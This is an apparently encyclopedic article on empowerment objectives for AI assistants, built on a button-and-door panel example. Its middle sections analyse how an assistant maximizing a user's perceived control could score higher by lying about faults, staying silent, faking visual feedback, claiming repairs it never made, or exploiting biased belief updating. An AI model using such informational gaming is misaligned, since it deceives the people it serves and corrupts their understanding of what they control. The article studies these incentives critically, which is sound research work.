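# Perceived and actual control in human-empowerment objectives for AI assistants

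## Empowerment as a measure of a person's control

In artificial intelligence research, empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's choice of action determines what happens afterwards. An agent scores high if it can bring about many distinguishable outcomes and zero if its actions make no difference. The agent's wishes are not part of the calculation. Researchers at the University of Hertfordshire introduced the measure in 2005 as a possible drive that would lead organisms and robots to seek situations where they had more influence. Later work applied it to other people, with an AI assistant that would choose actions to raise its user's empowerment.

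Computing a person's empowerment requires the probability of each outcome given each of her actions. Using the probabilities she believes gives a measure of the control she perceives, while using the true probabilities gives a measure of the control her environment offers. An assistant that maximizes either measure may raise it in ways that don't benefit her.

### Mutual information and channel capacity

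A person presses one of two buttons on a panel, and one of two doors opens. The wiring may be straight, so that button 1 opens door 1 and button 2 opens door 2. It may be crossed, so that button 1 opens door 2 and button 2 opens door 1. Or it may be dead, so that door 1 opens whichever button she presses.

Information theory, which Claude Shannon developed in 1948 to analyse communication lines, offers a way to put a number on her control over the doors. It starts from entropy, the uncertainty about a variable before anyone observes it:

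H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

If both doors are equally likely to open, the entropy is 1 bit. If door 1 opens nine times in ten, it is about 0.47 bits, since an observer who always bets on door 1 will seldom be surprised. If door 1 opens every time, it is 0. Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains on average once the observer knows Y. Mutual information is the difference between the two. With A for the button and S′ for the door that opens:

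I(A;S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|A)

This is the number of bits by which learning the button reduces the observer's uncertainty about the door.

If the wiring is straight, the button she presses determines which door opens, so H(S′|A) is 0 and the mutual information equals the entropy of the doors. This is 1 bit if she presses each button half the time, 0.47 bits if she presses button 1 nine times in ten, and 0 if she always presses button 1. Only her habits differ between these cases, not the wiring, so mutual information is a poor measure of what the panel allows her to do.

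Channel capacity removes the habits by taking the largest value that any pattern of pressing could produce:

C = max over p(a) of I(A;S′)

In Shannon's setting, a sender puts a signal into a line and a receiver gets a version of it that may be garbled. Capacity is the highest rate at which any code could send information through the line reliably, and it depends only on the line. For the panel with straight wiring, the maximum is reached when each button is pressed half the time, and the capacity is 1 bit. Crossed wiring also gives 1 bit, because the button still determines which door opens. Dead wiring gives 0 bits, because door 1 opens whichever button is pressed. Noise gives values in between. If a loose contact makes each button open the wrong door one time in ten, the capacity is 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits.

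Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in an introductory chapter titled *Empowerment* that when every action has one certain outcome, capacity equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct reachable outcomes. Two reachable doors give log₂ 2 = 1 bit, one gives log₂ 1 = 0 bits, and a third button that also opened door 1 would not increase capacity.

### The definition of 2005 and its inputs

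Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, the paper that introduced the measure, treated an agent's body and surroundings as a communication line of this kind. The agent sends by acting and receives through its own sensors. The aim was a single utility function to cover cases that researchers otherwise handle one at a time, such as sugar concentration for a bacterium, social status for a chimpanzee and money for a person. All of these, they argued, matter because they bring more options. Counting the available actions would be the obvious way to measure options, but different actions can have the same result and one action can have different results on different occasions. Capacity allows for both. Their definition is

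Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A;S′)

where A is an action or a sequence of n actions, and S′ is the state of the agent's sensors afterwards. The formula has four inputs, and each leaves room for a choice.

The actions are whatever the agent could do within the chosen time horizon. For the panel, these are two presses. When the horizon spans several steps, each action is a whole sequence, and most work assumes that the agent chooses the sequence in advance and does not react to what it sees along the way.

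The maximum is taken over p(a), the distribution over actions. Klyubin and colleagues asked the reader to imagine an agent with "free will" that can perform any sequence of actions. Later authors call this the free-choice assumption, meaning that the person could adopt any distribution over her actions, regardless of what she wants or knows. Her empowerment is therefore no lower if she has no interest in door 2 or has never noticed button 2.

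The action-outcome probabilities, p(s′|a), describe the line itself, and they have to be causal. Suppose a panel has no working wires, and a timer opens one of two doors at random after a lamp announces which one is next. If the person at the panel always presses the matching button, the recorded presses and door openings share 1 bit of mutual information, even though the buttons do nothing. Salge and colleagues therefore define the probabilities by intervention, which here means setting the button from outside, regardless of the lamp, and observing what the door does. Under this definition, her empowerment is 0. The formula doesn't specify who supplies the probabilities, and this causes most of the difficulties discussed below.

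The outcome variable, S′, determines which differences between outcomes count. Turning a page with the left hand or the right hand gives the same outcome if S′ includes only the visible page, but two different outcomes if it also includes the feeling of the moving hand. Klyubin and colleagues chose the agent's own perceptions as S′. They explained the choice with the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that you can make a particular neuron in your brain fire. If you never perceive the effect, directly or indirectly, you will never know you have this control, and by their definition it adds nothing to your empowerment. They explicitly set aside how much influence an agent appears to have from a "god's eye view". This is sensible for an organism choosing its own behaviour, because it has only its senses to go by. An assistant acting on someone else's behalf may perceive far more than that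 person does, so the choice is harder to defend in that case.

None of the four inputs concerns value. An animal that lives in total darkness has more empowerment if it can produce a flash it can see, and Klyubin and colleagues point out that this holds whether or not the flash is useful.

### Empowering another person

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, applied the measure to the human beside a robot instead of to the robot itself. They wanted a general guideline for robots that did not depend, as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws do, on words such as "harm", whose definition people dispute. The robot chooses the actions that maximize the capacity from the human's actions to the human's sensors. In one simulation, a laser beam bars a person's way, and the robot can block the beam without damage. Her empowerment is highest when the robot stands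 in the beam, but only if she is close enough to walk through. It drops when the robot stands right next to her, because the robot is then an obstacle. Maximizing this one quantity leads the robot both to help her and to keep out of her way, without any information about where she wants to go.

The paper also considers the robot's own empowerment as a stand-in for self-preservation, and the human's influence over what the robot senses as a stand-in for obedience. It conjectures that both might emerge from maximizing human empowerment alone over a long enough horizon. It presents the simulations as proofs of principle and lists several conditions, including that the robot must identify the human, her possible actions and the way she perceives the world. With a short horizon, any restriction also counts as a loss, even one that would benefit her later. The calculations use a model of the environment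 that the paper assumes to be accurate, and they don't include what the simulated person believes about lasers and robots.

The main advantage of this approach is that the assistant does not need to infer the person's goals. It can repair a dead panel, making door 2 available to her, without needing to know whether she wants it. In the best-known alternative, the assistance game, the assistant starts out uncertain of the person's utility function and learns about it from her behaviour. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that this requires the person to have a true utility function that can be identified. They cite work arguing that human goals change, that behaviour does not uniquely determine them, and that predictions of them remain uncertain. The assistant they propose considers a wide range of goals the person might have, without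 forming a belief about which ones she holds.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, give a more practical version of the motive. A coding assistant built on a language model often writes a long block of code that contains one wrong assumption, and the programmer has to spend time repairing it. Asking her what she intends would interrupt her. Their line of work began with AvE, an algorithm that estimates a person's empowerment from random simulated actions, continued with a variant called effective empowerment, and led to a training method for language models. While a programmer types boilerplate, her next keystrokes are predictable, so they carry little information about the future of the program. The method therefore trains the assistant to complete text as long as a language model can predict it, and to stop where the programmer has a real decision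 to make.

In a study with 18 programmers, participants preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often. With a simulated programmer, the assistant raised the success rate on hard coding problems by an average of 192% over a baseline trained by ordinary fine-tuning. These results are encouraging for a goal-free objective, but the study is small and the quantity used in training differs noticeably from the 2005 formula. The method estimates how predictable a stretch of text is, which the authors connect to an approximate upper bound on empowerment under certain assumptions. An assistant that only suggests the next lines of code also has little opportunity to mislead a programmer about what she can do.

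One drawback of ignoring goals, Salge and colleagues note, is that an empowerment maximizer will not seek out a desired state that offers few options. For example, an assistant that maximizes the number of available exits would not help a person who wants to settle into a quiet room with only one. Heitzig and Potham object more generally that channel capacity has no clear interpretation in terms of the ability to attain goals, and they replace it with a measure of power based on goal attainment. Ellis and colleagues present empowerment as an alternative to training on human preferences, and they list manipulation among the hazards of such training. But it is far from clear that an empowerment objective avoids this hazard once the assistant can affect what the person believes.

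### Objective, subjective and "true" empowerment

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, most clearly state the question of whose probabilities to use. They use empowerment to grade the agency of simulated systems, and they distinguish three quantities. Objective empowerment uses the environment's true action-outcome probabilities and measures the control an agent could have in principle. Subjective empowerment uses the probabilities the agent believes and measures the control it thinks it has. The more accurate the agent's beliefs, the closer this value is to the objective one. The third quantity, "true empowerment", is what the agent can actually do, and is ideally what one would want to measure.

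They say that they lack an operational definition of this last quantity. They write that such a definition would have to deal with two departures from the ideal case: an agent's beliefs may be wrong, and its goals and preferences restrict which actions it will take, contrary to the free-choice assumption. When the agent is a person, a plainer name for the quantity is usable control, meaning what she can bring about given what she knows, measured in the true environment.

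Wilson and colleagues draw a separate contrast between potential and actual empowerment. Potential empowerment is the ordinary formula, which assumes the agent chooses its actions freely. Actual empowerment is calculated using only the distributions over actions that the agent would adopt given its preferences. They borrow an example from Daniel Polani, one of the inventors of the measure. A footballer with the ball has high potential empowerment over where it goes next. In front of an open goal, the same player will do only one thing, so their actual empowerment shrinks.

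Objective and subjective empowerment differ in the action-outcome probabilities they use, while potential and actual empowerment differ in the distribution over actions, so "actual" here does not mean "objective". One can combine the two distinctions freely; Wilson and colleagues, for example, compute subjective potential empowerment. The 2013 introduction, however, uses "actual empowerment" for something close to the objective quantity, as opposed to an agent's own estimate, and "actual control" is a natural phrase for the same thing. Low actual empowerment in Wilson's sense can be a sign that a person knows what she wants. On the panel, for example, a person who wants door 1 and knows that the wiring is straight will press button 1 every time. Her actual empowerment is then 0 bits, although her objective empowerment is 1 bit and she gets exactly what she wants.

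Their worked example shows that information alone can raise empowerment. An agent in a T-shaped maze can go left, go right or visit a cue. One arm, chosen at random, holds cheese and the other an electric shock, and the agent cannot leave either arm once it enters. At the start its empowerment is 1 bit, because left and right offer the same even chance of cheese or shock and so count as one action. Inside either arm it is 0. After the agent visits the cue, which shows where the cheese is, all three actions lead to different expected observations and empowerment rises to log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. This rise corresponds to a real gain, because the agent now knows where the cheese is and can reach it reliably.

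The example is a limited guide to people. The agent's beliefs are set equal to the true probabilities, so the example contains no case of mistaken belief. The maze also had to be simplified. A standard software version distinguishes 24 observations, so each action leads to its own set of them, and empowerment is at its maximum before the agent has learned anything.

The word "true" is also ambiguous in the maze. An onlooker who knew the location of the cheese would compute 1.58 bits from the start, while the agent computes 1 bit by averaging over both possible locations. Both sets of probabilities are correct, given what each party knows. Salge and colleagues report that, in general, empowerment that ignores the state of the world is never greater than the average over states that the agent can tell apart. For the panel, if straight and crossed wiring are equally likely, each button opens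 each door half the time, and the capacity computed from these averaged probabilities is 0 bits, although either wiring alone gives 1 bit. Objective empowerment for the panel means the value under the actual wiring.

The three quantities can easily differ. The table lists both capacities and, for usable control, how often a person gets the door she wants with a single press.

| Wiring | What she believes | Objective | Subjective | Gets the door she wants |
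|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Straight | 1 bit | 1 bit | Always |
| Crossed | Straight | 1 bit | 1 bit | Never |
| Straight | Straight or crossed, equally likely | 1 bit | 0 bits | Half the time, by guessing |
| Dead | Dead | 0 bits | 0 bits | Only if she wants door 1 |
| Dead | Straight | 0 bits | 1 bit | Only if she wants door 1 |

An assistant that can speak, label, display and conceal can change some of these quantities without changing the others or touching the wiring. If it tells the owner of a dead panel that the buttons work, her subjective empowerment rises from 0 to 1 bit, but she can't open any more doors than before. If it discovers that the wiring has died and doesn't tell her, her subjective empowerment stays at 1 bit, when telling her would have lowered it to 0. If the outcome variable is what she sees, it can set up a screen that shows door 2 opening whenever she presses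 button 2, and the capacity from her buttons to her eyes becomes 1 bit while door 2 stays shut. These are all cases of informational gaming, which means raising the measured control by changing what the person sees, believes or is told, without raising her usable control.

The opposite failure occurs when help changes neither capacity. A person who believes that a crossed panel is straight opens the wrong door every time. A correct label would let her open the right one every time, but her objective and subjective empowerment would both stay at 1 bit.

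## Control computed from what the person believes

An assistant that maximizes subjective empowerment has to estimate what its user thinks her actions will do. It needs models of both her beliefs and the panel, but its score is computed only from the model of her beliefs. Anything it tells her can therefore change its score, even if the panel stays the same.

### Turning beliefs into bits

Write w for a possible wiring and b(w) for the person's credence in it, which is the probability she gives it. The assistant estimates these credences from what she has seen, heard and done. It then averages the action-outcome probabilities over the wirings, weighting each one by her credence:

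p_b(s′|a) = Σ b(w) p(s′|a,w)

Her subjective empowerment, C(b), is the capacity of this averaged channel.

In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) run this calculation for a simulated forager on a grid of 25 squares, with food sources in two opposite corners. The forager always knows its position and energy, but it can tell whether a corner holds food only by going there, so it keeps a probability that each corner has food. Its empowerment is the channel capacity between a sequence of five moves and what it observes at the end, averaged over the hidden state of the food. With five options at each step, there are 3,125 sequences. A horizon of ten steps would mean almost ten million, and they leave it out because it would take too much computation. The program can read the forager's beliefs exactly, whereas an assistant would have to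 estimate a person's beliefs.

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a standard procedure, finds the maximum mutual information. It starts from a distribution over actions, shifts weight towards the actions whose outcomes differ most from the average, and repeats this until the mutual information stops rising.

Suppose the person at the panel believes the wiring is equally likely to be straight or dead. Button 1 opens door 1 under either wiring. Button 2 opens door 2 if the wiring is straight and door 1 if it is dead, so in the averaged channel it opens each door half the time. This is a Z-channel, in which one input always arrives correctly and the other is sometimes received as the first. If she presses button 2 with probability p, the mutual information is h(p/2) − p, where h is the entropy of a two-way choice. *Mutual Information Bounds via Adjacency Events* (2015) derives this formula. Pressing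 each button half the time gives 0.311 bits. The algorithm's first step moves the split to about 54:46 in favour of button 1, whose effect is certain. It settles at 60:40, which gives the channel's capacity of 0.322 bits.

A closed formula covers the other cases. With q for her credence that the wiring is straight, the result in *On Linear Operator Channels over Finite Fields* (2010) becomes

C(q) = log₂(1 + q(1−q)^((1−q)/q))

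This gives 0.055 bits if she is 10% sure that the buttons work, 0.322 bits at 50% and 0.763 bits at 90%.

The averaging treats ignorance and chance alike. A person who thinks the wiring is 90% likely to be straight and 10% likely to be crossed has 0.53 bits of perceived control. So does a person who knows that a loose contact opens the wrong door one time in ten. Pressing a button once would remove the first person's uncertainty but not the second's. The version that Mylonas and Moreno-Bote use does not count this kind of learning within the horizon, because it projects the forager's beliefs forward without updating them on what the forager sees along the way.

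### Accurate information in the T-maze

In the T-maze of Wilson and colleagues, the calculation works as one would hope. At the start, averaging over the two layouts makes going left and going right the same gamble, so the agent's capacity is only 1 bit. Once the agent sees the cue, an arrow pointing to the cheese, it has only one layout to average over, and its capacity rises to 1.585 bits.

Wilson and colleagues take this as support for the general hypothesis that actions that reduce uncertainty about the environment lead to states of higher empowerment. They add that learning also depends on empowerment, since an agent stuck in one of the arms has 0 bits of empowerment and cannot learn anything more. An assistant that pointed out the arrow to a lost user would be rewarded for real help.

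In their maze, however, the arrow is always correct. If it pointed to the shock and the agent trusted it, the calculation would still give 1.585 bits, and the agent would walk into the shock. The hypothesis also fails for some true information. If a person thinks her panel is equally likely to be wired straight or dead, her computed control falls from 0.322 bits to 0 when she learns that it is dead.

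### The lie on the panel

Suppose half of all panels have straight wiring and half are dead. The person knows this but cannot tell which kind she has. The assistant has checked. The table gives the assistant's score under four ways of reporting, assuming she believes what it says and infers nothing from its silence.

| What the assistant does | Score if straight | Score if dead | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
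| Says nothing | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |
| Reports the wiring truthfully | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reports good news and keeps quiet about faults | 1 | 0.322 | 0.661 |
| Always says that the buttons work | 1 | 1 | 1 |

None of these policies changes which doors she can open. Whatever she believes, her best way to try to open door 2 is to press button 2, and that works only if the wiring is straight. The truthful report scores half as much as the lie, even though it is useful to her, since a person who knows that her panel is dead can call an electrician.

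The assistant gains most from hiding a fault when the person most needs a warning. Suppose she has used the panel for years and is 90% sure that it works, which gives her 0.763 bits of control as computed from her beliefs. The assistant then finds that a wire has burnt through. Telling her would reduce this figure to zero, while reassuring her would raise it by 0.237 bits. If the assistant had found only the loose contact, telling her the truth would have left her with 0.53 bits, a smaller loss.

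False certainty also raises the score. If she thinks straight and crossed wiring are equally likely, she has 0 bits, and any definite claim about the wiring that she believes brings her to 1. A false label raises the score as much as a true one, although it leaves her worse off than guessing, so the assistant has no reason to check the wiring before it speaks. It may even have a reason not to correct her mistakes. If she is certain that a crossed panel is straight, she already has 1 bit, and a correction that only half convinces her lowers that to 0.

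### When honesty scores highest

A more sceptical person would ask how the assistant decides what to report. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyses a receiver of this kind. A sender chooses a reporting policy, which fixes the probability of each message in each state of the world. Once the policy has produced a message, the sender cannot falsify or withhold it. The receiver knows the policy, sees the message and updates her beliefs by Bayes's rule.

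In their example, a prosecutor wants convictions, and a judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Three defendants in ten are guilty. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. When the result points to guilt, the judge puts the probability of guilt at exactly 50%, so she convicts. She convicts 60% of defendants overall, even though she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

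Bayes's rule requires only that the receiver's beliefs after the sender's message equal, on average, her beliefs before it. Whether the sender gains by blurring the truth therefore depends on the shape of the sender's payoff as a function of the receiver's beliefs. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that full disclosure is optimal if this function is convex, meaning that its value at the average of two beliefs never exceeds the average of its values at those beliefs. If the function is concave, saying nothing is optimal.

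Subjective empowerment is convex in the person's beliefs. The proof has three steps. First, the averaged channel is linear in her credences, so a belief halfway between two others gives a channel halfway between theirs. Second, for a fixed pattern of pressing, mutual information is a convex function of the channel, a textbook theorem that *Constructing Privacy Channels from Information Channels* (2019) restates. To see why, suppose a coin flip chooses between two wirings and an observer tries to infer the button from the door. Seeing the result of the flip can only help the observer, and averaging the two channels amounts to hiding it. Third, capacity is the largest mutual information over all patterns of pressing, and the maximum of convex functions is convex. *Universal bounds for imaging in scattering media* (2020) uses this last step to prove that capacity is convex for an optical channel.

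An assistant maximizing subjective empowerment therefore does best, on average, by telling a rational listener everything, provided that she knows its reporting policy. This conclusion is derived from standard results in information theory and economics and is not a published finding about assistants. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the sender's payoff depends on what the receiver does, whereas here it depends directly on what she believes. Their convexity argument still applies because it uses only the payoff at each belief.

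*Codes for the Z-channel* (2021) notes that the channel's capacity is convex in the error probability and falls from 1 bit to 0 as errors become more likely. Suppose three panels in ten work. If the assistant says nothing, the person believes her panel has a 30% chance of working, and the score is 0.177 bits. The prosecutor's policy, applied to the panel, would announce "it works" in 60% of cases and raise her belief to 50% each time. The average score would then be 0.6 × 0.322 = 0.193 bits, compared with 0.3 bits under full disclosure.

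The prosecutor gains from blurring because the payoff jumps from 0 to 1 when the judge's belief in guilt reaches 50%. Suppose an assistant earned its reward whenever the user answered yes to the question "Do you feel in control of the doors?", and she answered yes from 50% upwards. The assistant would face the same payoff as the prosecutor and would do best by misleading her in three out of seven dead cases. Measuring control in bits instead of by her answer removes that incentive.

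Honesty can score the same as silence, because convexity does not guarantee that it scores strictly more. If a dead panel always opens the same door, either door 1 or door 2, the person has 0 bits of control whatever she believes about which door it is. Telling her which one does not raise the assistant's score, although she may well want to know which door to stand at.

### Listeners who trust the assistant

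The argument requires the person's beliefs to average out to the prior. This fails when she believes a lie, because she is certain after every message that the buttons work, though they work on only half of the panels.

Partial scepticism is not enough to restore the result. Suppose she is 90% sure that the assistant always reports truthfully, and thinks that otherwise it always says "it works". Hearing "it works" raises her belief that the panel works to 91%, which gives 0.778 bits of perceived control, and hearing "it is dead" lowers both to 0. An assistant that always says "it works" scores 0.778, while a truthful one scores that only when the panel works, and so averages 0.389. The ratio is two to one at every level of trust, because the truthful assistant says "it works" in only half of the cases. General caution about the assistant's claims is therefore a poor substitute for knowing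 what it actually does.

Experience also gives her some protection, because pressing button 2 once exposes the lie unless the assistant can fake the feedback too. False claims therefore raise the score most for options she rarely tries, such as an emergency exit. The score is computed from what the assistant's model of her predicts she will believe, so if the model overestimates how credulous she is, the assistant will tell lies that do not convince her.

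### Assistants that cannot commit

Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the sender is bound to its policy. Without that commitment, the sender's claims are what economists call cheap talk, messages that don't directly affect its payoff and that the listener cannot verify. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) uses a simple constraint on senders whose preferences are the same in every state. In equilibrium, where the listener interprets each message according to how the sender actually uses it, every message in use must give the sender the same payoff. If "it works" gave the assistant a higher payoff than "it is dead", the assistant would say "it works" whatever it had found.

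When the wiring is either straight or dead, the assistant's score always rises with the person's credence that it is straight. Messages that give the assistant the same score must therefore leave her with the same credence, so she learns nothing from them and gets no warning when the wiring is dead. The assistant scores 0.322 bits, the same as if it had stayed silent, whereas honest reports that she could rely on would have given it 0.5 bits.

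The outcome is better when the wiring is either straight or crossed. Both "it is straight" and "it is crossed" give her 1 bit, so the assistant gains nothing by swapping them, and she can believe an honest report. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, give the general rule in terms of a curve that plots the sender's payoff against the listener's credence. A sender that can commit to a reporting rule can reach the curve's concave envelope, which draws a straight line across any dip. Without commitment, it can reach only the quasiconcave envelope, which fills a dip up to the lower of its two rims. The curve for straight or dead wiring only rises, so it has no dip to fill, whereas the curve for straight or crossed wiring has a dip with both rims at 1 bit. For games with two possible states, *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives*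 (2023) finds that the sender can still secure the quasiconcave value if its preferences depend slightly on the state.

Lipnowski and Ravid also observe that such a sender gains credibility by "degrading self-serving information". Suppose crossed panels always have the loose contact, so that a known crossed panel gives 0.53 bits and a known straight one gives 1. A fully honest assistant would have an incentive to say "straight" every time. Its reports become credible only if "straight" gives fewer bits, which happens if it also says "straight" in one out of eight crossed cases. When she hears "straight", she is then 89% sure that the panel is straight, and both messages give 0.53 bits. A binding policy of full honesty would have averaged 0.77 bits.

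An assistant that can withhold evidence but not forge it can recover much of what is lost under cheap talk. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that equilibrium outcomes in this case are the same as with full commitment, as long as the receiver knows which test the sender ran. For example, if the assistant can demonstrate any working circuit but does not demonstrate a particular one, the person concludes that it is dead.

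This inference weakens if the assistant may not have run a test at all. If she knows that it checks 80% of panels and shows a result only when the panel works, its silence leaves her believing there is a one in six chance that the panel works, which gives the assistant 0.094 bits. Reporting the fault would give it 0 bits, so it stays silent, and she cannot tell a faulty panel from an unchecked one. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) studies senders who choose which verifiable results to disclose. They can reach the commitment outcome if the chance that they were unable to run any test is low enough for the listener's worst belief to arise from a mixture of untested and bad cases. In the panel example, the worst belief under full honesty is certainty that the wiring is dead, which no such mixture can produce. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) finds that, when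 payoffs rise with the listener's belief and the ideal policy would require messages that she has reason to doubt, the spread of her beliefs about the sender's type determines whether the sender can reach the commitment payoff.

A developer can fix an assistant's reporting policy before anyone uses it, so commitment is less far-fetched for software than for a salesman. But the user has to know the policy too. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of medical journals, which accept a clinical trial only if the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling anyone. Letting the user see a log of every test the assistant runs would serve a similar purpose for the panel. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* cites results in which reputation can also replace commitment, at least approximately and under some conditions.

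### Different starting beliefs and biased updating

Sender and receiver in the 2011 model start from the same prior. An assistant often starts out knowing more than its user, and this alone can make silence the best policy, even towards a perfectly rational listener. Suppose the user is 90% sure that her panel works, while the assistant knows that only one in ten panels of this age do. By the assistant's estimate, full disclosure would give her 1 bit with probability 0.1 and 0 bits otherwise, an average of 0.1 bits. Saying nothing leaves her at 0.763 bits. Disclosure beats silence only if the assistant's own probability that the panel works is above 76%, so the measure discourages honesty towards people who are too optimistic. Alonso and Câmara study such disagreements in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*. In one of their examples, a politician designs an experiment to get more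 effort out of a bureaucrat. No experiment helps the politician if the two share a prior, and the paper asks what changes if they do not.

People may also update their beliefs incorrectly. In *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), de Clippel and Zhang extend the geometric method to a large class of biased updating rules. Under these rules, according to *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), the listener forms her belief as if she first computed the correct Bayesian belief and then distorted it. The assistant's score is then the capacity at the distorted belief, and this score need not be a convex function of the correct belief.

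Suppose again that half of the panels work, and that the person treats any probability of 90% or more as certainty. The assistant can say "it works" for every working panel and for one dead panel in nine. The correct belief after this message is exactly 90%, but she rounds it up to certainty, and the average score rises from 0.5 to 0.556 bits. A smoother bias has a similar effect. Under Grether's rule, a common model of biased updating, she might overreact to evidence by squaring its strength. Odds of 9 to 1 then become 81 to 1, and the same policy averages 0.53 bits. In both cases, a small amount of overclaiming scores higher than honesty, even though she knows the policy and the assistant follows it.

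An assistant that talks to the same person every day can also release information in stages. A sender never gains from doing this when the listener is Bayesian, but Azrieli and Das (2025) prove in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* that the sender does gain in several standard settings when the listener's updating is biased. Experiments on illusions of control address how far real people depart from Bayes's rule in judging their own control.

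### Assistants that also set the wiring

In the persuasion model, the sender cannot change the receiver's payoffs, so the state of the world stays fixed while the sender communicates. An assistant that can rewire the panel does not fit this model. If the person can inspect the wiring, the extra power helps. Repairing every dead panel and showing her the result scores 1 bit every time, compared with 0.5 bits for honest reports on panels the assistant leaves unchanged.

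If she cannot inspect the wiring, a repair affects the score only by changing what she believes about it. An unannounced repair therefore adds nothing to the score, while a false claim of repair adds as much as a real repair if she trusts the claim. If repairs have any downside for the assistant, it would make the claim and skip the work. It could also disconnect a working panel to save electricity without lowering its score, as long as she does not notice. A rational person would expect this and discount what the assistant says about repairs, so it would gain little from doing them.

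### The case for using her beliefs

Despite these failures, there are good reasons to start from what the person believes. Wilson and colleagues point out that researchers have the true action-outcome probabilities in small simulated environments but typically not in large, complex ones. In an explainable model, by contrast, they can read the agent's beliefs directly. Salge and colleagues had already noted that an agent can only approximate its own empowerment, and that a poor model of the world will skew the result. An assistant computing its user's objective empowerment would have the same difficulty with every action she might take.

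The argument is somewhat weaker because the assistant has to infer her beliefs from her words and behaviour, and can get them wrong, whereas a simulated agent's beliefs can be inspected directly. But the assistant can ask her what she thinks button 2 does, and she can usually answer.

The other reason concerns options that the person does not know about. Suppose the panel has a third button, hidden behind a cover, that opens a third door. Objective empowerment rises immediately from 1 bit to 1.58, but subjective empowerment stays at 1 bit until she learns of the button. An assistant that installs such a button gets no reward until it shows her the button, and the same is true of a feature buried in a menu or a right she has never heard of. This is the T-maze result applied to another person, in that subjective empowerment rewards explanation and objective empowerment does not. It also rewards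 false explanation, so its designers would need another way to keep her beliefs accurate, such as a penalty for false ones. Nor does it protect options she has not yet discovered, since the assistant could seal the third door before she heard of it and lose no reward.

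## How people's sense of control departs from the control they have

An assistant can gain from lying about the panel only if a person's sense of control can change while her actual control stays the same. Psychologists have looked for gaps between the two since the 1970s, mostly with games of chance, and software designers have created some deliberately. The gaps exist, but several of the best-known results have turned out to be smaller or harder to interpret than they first seemed.

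### Lotteries and coin tosses

In *The Illusion of Control*, Langer (1975) named the phenomenon and defined it as an expectation of personal success "inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant". She predicted that people would become overconfident in a game of chance if it had some features of a game of skill, such as a competitor, a choice to make or a period of involvement.

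In the best-known of Langer's six studies, an experimenter sold lottery tickets to people at work. Some buyers chose their ticket and others were handed one, though every ticket had the same chance of winning. Buyers who had chosen their ticket were about twice as likely to refuse to sell it. In the sixth study, participants received the three numbers on their ticket either one at a time over successive days or all at once. On the day of the draw, the experimenter offered to swap the ticket for one in another lottery with obviously better odds. In their review of the series, Clark and Wohl (2021) report that 64% of the people who had received their numbers gradually kept their original ticket, compared with 32% of the others.

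*Deployment of Personal Luck* divides Langer's illusion into two errors: people first mistake a chance event for a controllable one, and then believe that they are able to control it. On the panel, she would make the first error if she thought that a dead button works, and the second if she thought that she knew which button to press. Subjective empowerment reflects the first error, but it does not reflect the second if she already thinks the buttons determine the doors.

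Langer's definition also concerns the chance of success, which differs from channel capacity. When all tickets have the same odds, the choice of ticket carries 0 bits about winning. If a buyer believes her favourite ticket has two chances in a thousand and every other ticket has one, her perceived control over winning is only about 0.0001 bits. Doubling the imagined odds would therefore hardly change an assistant's score, whereas a false belief about a door can change it by a whole bit.

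The ticket studies also may not have measured overconfidence, because people can be reluctant to trade a ticket without having any illusion about its odds. Bar-Hillel and Neter gave students lottery tickets and offered them another ticket plus a small sum of money in exchange. Fewer than half accepted, while more than 90% accepted the same offer when the object was a pen. Their controls ruled out that students overestimated the odds of their own ticket. They attributed the reluctance to regret, since a person who gives away a ticket, unlike a pen, may later learn that it won.

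*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) presents the largest challenge to earlier work on choice and the illusion of control. It reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, some online and some in a laboratory. Choosing rarely made people feel more likely to get the outcome they preferred, except when it actually made that outcome more likely. Many researchers had taken the earlier work as evidence that even a trivial choice could improve people's welfare. If the new result holds generally, an assistant that offers its user meaningless choices would do little to increase her sense of control.

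Findings on misleading feedback have replicated somewhat better. Langer and Roth's *Heads I win, tails it's chance* (1975) had people predict the outcomes of a purely chance task, and varied when the successes came. FORRT's public record of replications lists two later attempts by Eben and colleagues. The first, *Outcome sequences and illusion of control* (2023), reproduced the original finding online, although the effect was smaller than they expected. FORRT lists the second as mixed, but early wins again affected people's estimates of their own ability to predict. An assistant that operated the doors could exploit this by opening the matching door for the first few presses and leaving the person to assume that later presses would work too.

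### Feeling powerful

A person's sense of control may also depend on her position relative to other people. Fast, Gruenfeld and colleagues (2009) report in *Illusory Control* that feeling powerful led people to perceive control over outcomes beyond their reach. They primed this feeling in two experiments and, in another, assigned participants to be managers or subordinates. Perceived control statistically accounted for part of the effect of power on optimism, self-esteem and readiness to act. A fourth experiment ruled out good mood as the explanation.

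In one measure, 73% of participants chose to roll a die themselves. This is weaker evidence of perceived control than it seems, since some people may enjoy rolling dice or want to take part.

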